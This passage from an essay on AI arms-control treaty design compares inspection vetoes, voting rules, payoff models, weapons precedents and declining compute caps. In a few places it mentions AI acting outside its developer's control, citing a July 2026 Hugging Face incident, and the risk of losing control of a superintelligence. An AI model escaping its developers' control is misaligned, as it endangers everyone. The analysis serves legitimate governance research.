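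These times also mean that an inspection would often come too late to interrupt the training. Traces of uranium can stay on surfaces for years, but a finished model is a file that its owner can copy elsewhere and delete. Inspectors might still find the chips, and hiding that many would be a violation whatever their use.

Banned research leaves even less physical evidence. The proposal would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and it estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. A group that small could be tracked, though the researchers' own governments would control much of the access to them.

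### China asks to inspect an American data centre

Suppose Chinese satellites detect a building in Nevada that uses enough power for 10,000 H100-equivalents. The building is not on the American register, and the United States says it is used for ordinary cloud computing. China requests an inspection.

| Rule | What China needs | Can the United States stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 draft | A majority of the council, or eight votes if all fifteen vote | No |
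| November 2025 draft, Article III | American consent | Yes |
| Chemical weapons rule, applied to fifteen seats | Two other members that do not vote to stop it | No |
| UN Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | Yes |

Under the September draft, the council could spend up to 24 hours looking for consensus, almost as long as 10,000 chips would need for a banned run. Then it would vote. Article III does not exclude the two countries concerned, so if all fifteen members voted, China and the United States would each need seven other members' votes. The result would probably depend on elected members with little AI industry of their own, and both countries could offer them aid or trade for their votes. If abstentions did not count, the request might pass by five votes to four. The United States could still try to persuade five other members to stay away with it, which would leave the council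 without a quorum.

If the building were on the register, the November draft would make a special request largely unnecessary, because declared sites are open to inspection and a Chinese inspector would already have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP. But the building is undeclared, and under Article III the council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States could block one.

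China could retaliate, though, by withholding its inspectors' approval from every American training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and vetoing exceptions for American companies. That might persuade Washington to open the building. But the United States could do the same to Chinese companies, so the dispute might end with neither country training anything above 10²² FLOP. People who mainly want to stop AI development might not mind that outcome, but the two governments would have less reason to stay in the agreement.

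Under the convention on chemical weapons, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. On a fifteen-member council, stopping one would take twelve votes. If the country requesting the inspection and the country to be inspected could not take part, as under the convention, thirteen members would remain. To get an inspection, China would need only two of them to vote against stopping it, abstain or stay away. China and the United States could each probably get an inspection whenever they wanted one. Both would have to expect frequent requests, some of them attempts to see a competitor's equipment.

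In the Security Council, China could propose a resolution ordering the United States to admit inspectors, and the American veto would defeat it. China could argue that the inspection was a procedural matter, which no member can veto, but in 1945 it joined the Charter's other sponsors in insisting that the veto apply from the investigation stage onwards.

If the United States asked to inspect a building in China, it would face the same obstacles under each rule. A government choosing between the rules would have to estimate how often it would make and receive inspection requests. The United States has most of the world's largest AI data centres, so it has more sites for others to suspect, but it may also trust China's declarations less.

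## Would a veto leave an AI treaty with only vague commitments?

A pessimist about AI treaties could argue as follows:

1. A measure to limit frontier AI works only if it constrains the United States and China.
2. Each of them will have a veto, either because the voting rule grants it or because it can stay out.
3. A veto holder rejects any measure that leaves it worse off than having no agreement.
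4. Strict limits would leave at least one of the two worse off than having no agreement.

Therefore the two countries will accept only vague commitments.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. They rule out strict limits on both the United States and China, but a weak measure doesn't have to be vague. The two countries could agree to tell each other within 24 hours whenever an AI system breaks into another organisation's network. That duty would be binding and precise and would burden neither country much. A veto holder that dislikes a burden can bargain for a smaller one instead of looser wording. The premises also allow strict rules that apply only to other countries.

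### Can anyone limit AI without the two leaders?

For now, a measure does have to constrain both countries, because a treaty without them would mainly restrict states that are far from building the systems it was meant to prevent. The security bodies that Wasil and colleagues reviewed often gave permanent or fixed seats to powerful or technologically advanced states, presumably for similar reasons.

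Other countries could try to slow both leaders by withholding chips and the machines that make them. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to take part, but Taiwan depends on American protection, and chipmakers everywhere rely on American design software. Such a coalition against the United States seems very unlikely.

Constraining the two leaders may not be enough later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most mental tasks. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

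It is also true that nobody can force either country to join. But refusing to join a treaty is a different power from blocking each decision under it. Suppose each country expects to inspect the other five times. An inspection of its rival is worth 3 to it, and an inspection at home costs it 2. If each can veto inspections on its own territory, none take place and both get 0. If neither can, each gets

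5 × 3 − 5 × 2 = 5.

The United States and China would therefore both join a treaty without a veto over inspections, although each would use that veto every time if it had one. This result depends on each country expecting to inspect about as often as it is inspected. If the United States expected eight inspections at home and only four in China, its net payoff would be 4 × 3 − 8 × 2 = −4, and it would stay out.

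A country that has joined can still leave, but it then also loses its inspections of the other side. It therefore gives up more by leaving than by casting a veto.

### When limits are better than no limits

It is hard to dispute that a veto holder rejects any agreement that leaves it worse off, provided "worse off" is measured against what would happen without the agreement rather than against the situation today. The status quo was fixed in the earlier bargaining model, but in AI both governments expect it to change quickly, perhaps in their rival's favour.

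Rendall and his co-authors argue that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to AGI, for three reasons. At most one of them could win. A race might start a war, for example if one government feared that the other would soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. And the winner might lose control of the AGI it had built, which would endanger everyone.

A simple calculation shows when these dangers would outweigh the hope of winning. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth −10, and a disaster with uncontrolled AI is worth −50 whoever is ahead. Limits that both countries obey are worth 1. A country with a 70 per cent chance of winning expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 if there is no disaster. If *d* is the probability of a disaster, racing is worth

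(1 − *d*) × 4 − 50*d* = 4 − 54*d*.

This falls below 1 when *d* is greater than about 5.6 per cent. The last column below adds a 20 per cent chance that the rival secretly breaks the limits and wins, which reduces the value of the limits from 1 to 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2.

| Chance of winning the race | Risk of disaster that makes limits better, if the rival obeys | The same, if the rival may cheat |
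|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Any, even zero | Above 2.4 per cent |
| 70 per cent | Above 5.6 per cent | Above 9.6 per cent |
| 90 per cent | Above 12.1 per cent | Above 15.9 per cent |

The values are invented, but they help show where the disagreement lies. Two evenly matched countries could both prefer limits even if neither feared a disaster. A country that believes it is far ahead would have to be much more worried about disaster before it preferred limits, and doubts about inspection make limits less attractive to everyone. So whether strict limits would leave either country worse off depends on what the two governments believe about the danger, the lead and the inspectors, and these beliefs can change.

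Fear of defeat may favour racing less than people assume. If limits are available, it is also a reason to accept them, because a race can be lost. Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, but this describes a government whose rival is racing anyway. In the example, the country with a 70 per cent chance of winning accepts limits once the risk of disaster exceeds 2.9 per cent, rather than 9.6 per cent, if defeat is as bad as a disaster. It does so even though its rival may cheat.

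### The incidents of 2026 and the American lead

The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 gave governments an example of AI acting outside its developer's control. Warnings have since come from inside the industry. VOA reported that Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

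These events should have raised estimates of the risk of disaster, but they seem to have had little effect on Donald Trump. In September he played down calls for a slowdown. In Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching, and said the United States was proud to lead the world in it. A government has reason to reject limits if it thinks the danger is small and its own lead is large.

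Even if the lead is smaller or shorter-lived than Trump believes, it could still prevent an agreement. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, recall that President Truman insisted the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had given him good reasons to expect one soon. They think countries can agree on limits most easily before any of them is far ahead, because it is hard to offer a leading country anything valuable enough in return for its lead.

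Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would give the country time to work on safety and let it negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack before the United States gained that lead and that Washington would use the time for safety. They see little sign of concern for safety in the current administration. Still, an American government with different priorities could use a lead as Aschenbrenner describes.

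The United States would lose more from a cap on training that lets China catch up than from a freeze on each country's stock of chips. But China would have good reason to reject a freeze, because it would make the American advantage permanent.

The two governments' agreement so far is about as vague as a pessimist would expect. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen excludes autonomous AI from "major military actions", according to Bessent's remarks in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but nobody has published a definition of a major action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

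The Shenzhen understanding is weak evidence about vetoes, however, since neither side is known to have proposed anything stricter and been refused. It also isn't clear that the two countries are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors find little sign of a race in China's public behaviour, and point out that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. If they are right, each country has less to fear from the other if there is no agreement, but may also give up less by accepting limits.

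### Which weapons great powers have agreed to limit

Emery-Xu and his co-authors reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century. They found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, meaning another weapon that could do much the same job. The treaties that look like exceptions have turned out not to be:

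- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that could harm the side using them, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons. British analysts thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to deterrence. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it flagrantly.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but not developing them. Few people thought weapons in space would be militarily effective at the time, and the superpowers had largely given up on them.
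- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences that would not have worked well enough to change the balance of power. The United States left in 2002, when such defences were starting to look feasible.

Other researchers find the record more encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements in over fifty years that required verification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as the strongest precedents for enforceable commitments and inspections on AI.

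These precedents show that rivals will accept intrusive checks, but the American–Soviet treaties mostly limited the numbers of a weapon that both sides kept. Emery-Xu and his co-authors explain that another warhead added little once each country could retaliate after any attack. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best counterexample because it applies the same rules to the great powers as to everyone else, though those powers had nuclear and conventional weapons to use instead of gas.

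The finding is still not decisive. People judge afterwards whether a weapon had a substitute, and they can describe almost any weapon that states gave up as replaceable or not very useful. Few technologies have been both powerful and irreplaceable, so few cases could have contradicted the finding. The main one was the atomic bomb, and the talks of 1946 to 1948 failed for several reasons besides its military value.

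The biological weapons case may support limits on AI. Great powers could give up germ weapons partly because the weapons endangered their own side. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have the same reason to give it up. Narrower military AI, such as systems for guiding drones, could also substitute for the most capable general systems if a treaty banned only those. But the Soviet violations suggest that a treaty still needs inspections even when the danger is shared.

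### Strict rules for everyone else

A country that uses its veto to avoid burdens on itself may be happy to impose them on others. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies is non-proliferation. Under this approach, a few states keep the technology and agree on how to use it, while the others give it up in return for some of its benefits.

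Great powers like this arrangement because it protects their advantage. It also requires less trust between them. A tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power much less than the first did, so a leading country can survive a violation by a minor one. And monitoring goods that cross borders is less intrusive than monitoring a rival's laboratories.

Despite the veto, the Security Council unanimously adopted a strong measure in 2004, Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The permanent members could accept it because it did not restrict their own arsenals. A similar resolution on AI might require every state to protect advanced models from theft and track large groups of chips, but the Trump administration is hostile to global rules, so even this might not pass.

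The November 2025 MIRI draft is similarly lopsided, since it gives the United States and China vetoes over other countries' training runs. Emery-Xu and his co-authors discuss a technical version of a veto, in which a run could not start without digital keys from several governments. They think the United States and China would be more willing to give each other a key to a third party's network than a key to their own networks.

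So a veto may well produce precise and binding rules, but the two countries with the most advanced projects would have the weakest limits. Most of the danger from development would therefore remain. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think non-proliferation could be enough if AI became safer as it improved, but not if each advance gave states another incentive to take new risks.

The arrangement also requires the leaders to agree on which countries to exclude, and the United States still treats China as one of them. Bessent said in November that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Even allies can struggle to maintain export controls together. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the strict Western system.

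### Keeping the veto for amendments but not inspections

If strict limits might benefit both countries, negotiators could try to confine the veto to decisions where it does the least harm. For example, they could let great powers veto changes to the treaty's main text but not inspections. Each would join knowing that a majority could not add to its basic duties without its consent, and neither could block an inspection if satellite images showed an undeclared data centre.

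Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can defeat an amendment by voting against it, but no party can block a challenge inspection alone. China, Russia and the United States have all stayed in, which is encouraging, but nobody has yet requested a challenge inspection that would test their willingness to remain.

A great power would be most likely to leave the treaty when an inspection might expose something it valued more, such as a secret military project. Leaving would at least be public, so other countries could treat it as a warning.

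AI changes quickly, so it is risky to put technical limits in treaty text that is hard to amend. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, September 2025) describes many of its thresholds as best guesses, so a real treaty would probably need to revise them often. The draft therefore lets a council majority change them. But a tighter training limit could hurt a great power more than most amendments would, and that power could not use its veto over amendments to block the change.

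As a compromise, the treaty could set a range, say 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, within which a majority could move the limit. Moving it outside the range would require an amendment. This would reduce the risk that a great power leaves, but rapid progress could make the whole range too loose within a few years.

### Consequences that follow without a vote

Negotiators could also agree in advance what happens after a violation, as they did with snapback in the Iran nuclear agreement. For example, if inspectors found more than 1,000 undeclared chips in a country, the other parties would have to stop selling it chips until it had declared them all. Governments would accept the rule before knowing whom it would hurt, and the accused country could not veto its use.

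A great power would have more reason to leave a treaty with this design than one that only allowed inspections, because it would face a penalty with no chance to bargain. It could also stay in and deny that the condition had been met, as Russia and China deny that snapback was valid. A condition based on the number of chips leaves less room for such disputes than one based on whether a model is dangerous. Rendall and his co-authors describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong.

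But a trigger based on chips would become less useful as better methods let developers do more with fewer of them. A trigger based on what a model can do would stay useful as methods improved, but it would lead to more arguments about whether it had been met. A treaty could use both, with a fixed penalty for undeclared chips and an automatic inspection, rather than a penalty, for a worrying test result.

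*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more thorough kind of automatic compliance. States would design their AI agents to obey instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. An agent might then refuse to attack another country's power grid without a council meeting. This could reduce the need to monitor what each government tells its agents to do, but other countries would have to be sure that the government wasn't keeping a second set of agents without the restriction. The proposal concerns how states use AI, so it would not by itself stop a company from training a more dangerous model.

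### Temporary orders by a director-general

The thirty-day emergency orders in both MIRI drafts are the fastest of the designs. They are also the easiest for a great power to tolerate, since it could usually wait a month for an order to lapse. It would probably fight hard over the appointment of the director-general, who would make the decisions.

Thirty days may be too short to work out how dangerous a new training method is, let alone to agree on a permanent response. If the council then deadlocked, the old limit would return while the method continued to spread.

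Drafters could reverse the default so that an order stayed in force until the council voted to end it. If the council had two members, each with a veto, either country could then keep the stricter limit in place indefinitely. The trailing country might do so just to stop the leader from advancing, and the leader would be tempted to leave the treaty. Extending the order to six months would give the council more time without letting one member make it permanent.

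### Limits that continue unless members change them

A training limit with no end date would survive a deadlock, as the sanctions on North Korea have. The moratorium in Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), could work this way. The United States and China would each need the other's consent to loosen the limit, so a veto would keep it strict.

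If an AI limit had no expiry date, a country that no longer thought it necessary could escape it only by leaving the treaty. The long embargo on Iraq made governments wary of open-ended measures for a similar reason, and an AI limit would restrict the veto holders themselves. An expiry date would make it easier for the veto holders to join, but either could then end the limit by vetoing its renewal.

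A fixed limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. Negotiators could respond by making it fall automatically. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to

10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP

after three years to remain equally strict. The schedule would be wrong if progress were faster or slower than expected. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite a finding that the computation needed in computer vision halves every six months, which is a factor of four a year. At that rate, a run at the reduced limit would produce a model that had originally needed 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the factor were only two, the limit would be more than three times as strict as intended, and countries would have a stronger reason to leave.

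Even a perfect schedule would eventually become impossible to enforce. After ten years of threefold annual improvements, the limit would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 chip could reach in under five hours. Progress may slow before then, and governments could also try to slow it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests protecting AI research organisations' algorithms and data so that advances do not spread.

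If limits can only gain time, their value depends on how the two countries use it. Rendall and his co-authors think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if other initiatives fail, and would make it more likely that whoever first deployed a superintelligence knew how to control it. Such research would not require either government to give up its lead or admit inspectors, but each would have to decide which results were safe to share.
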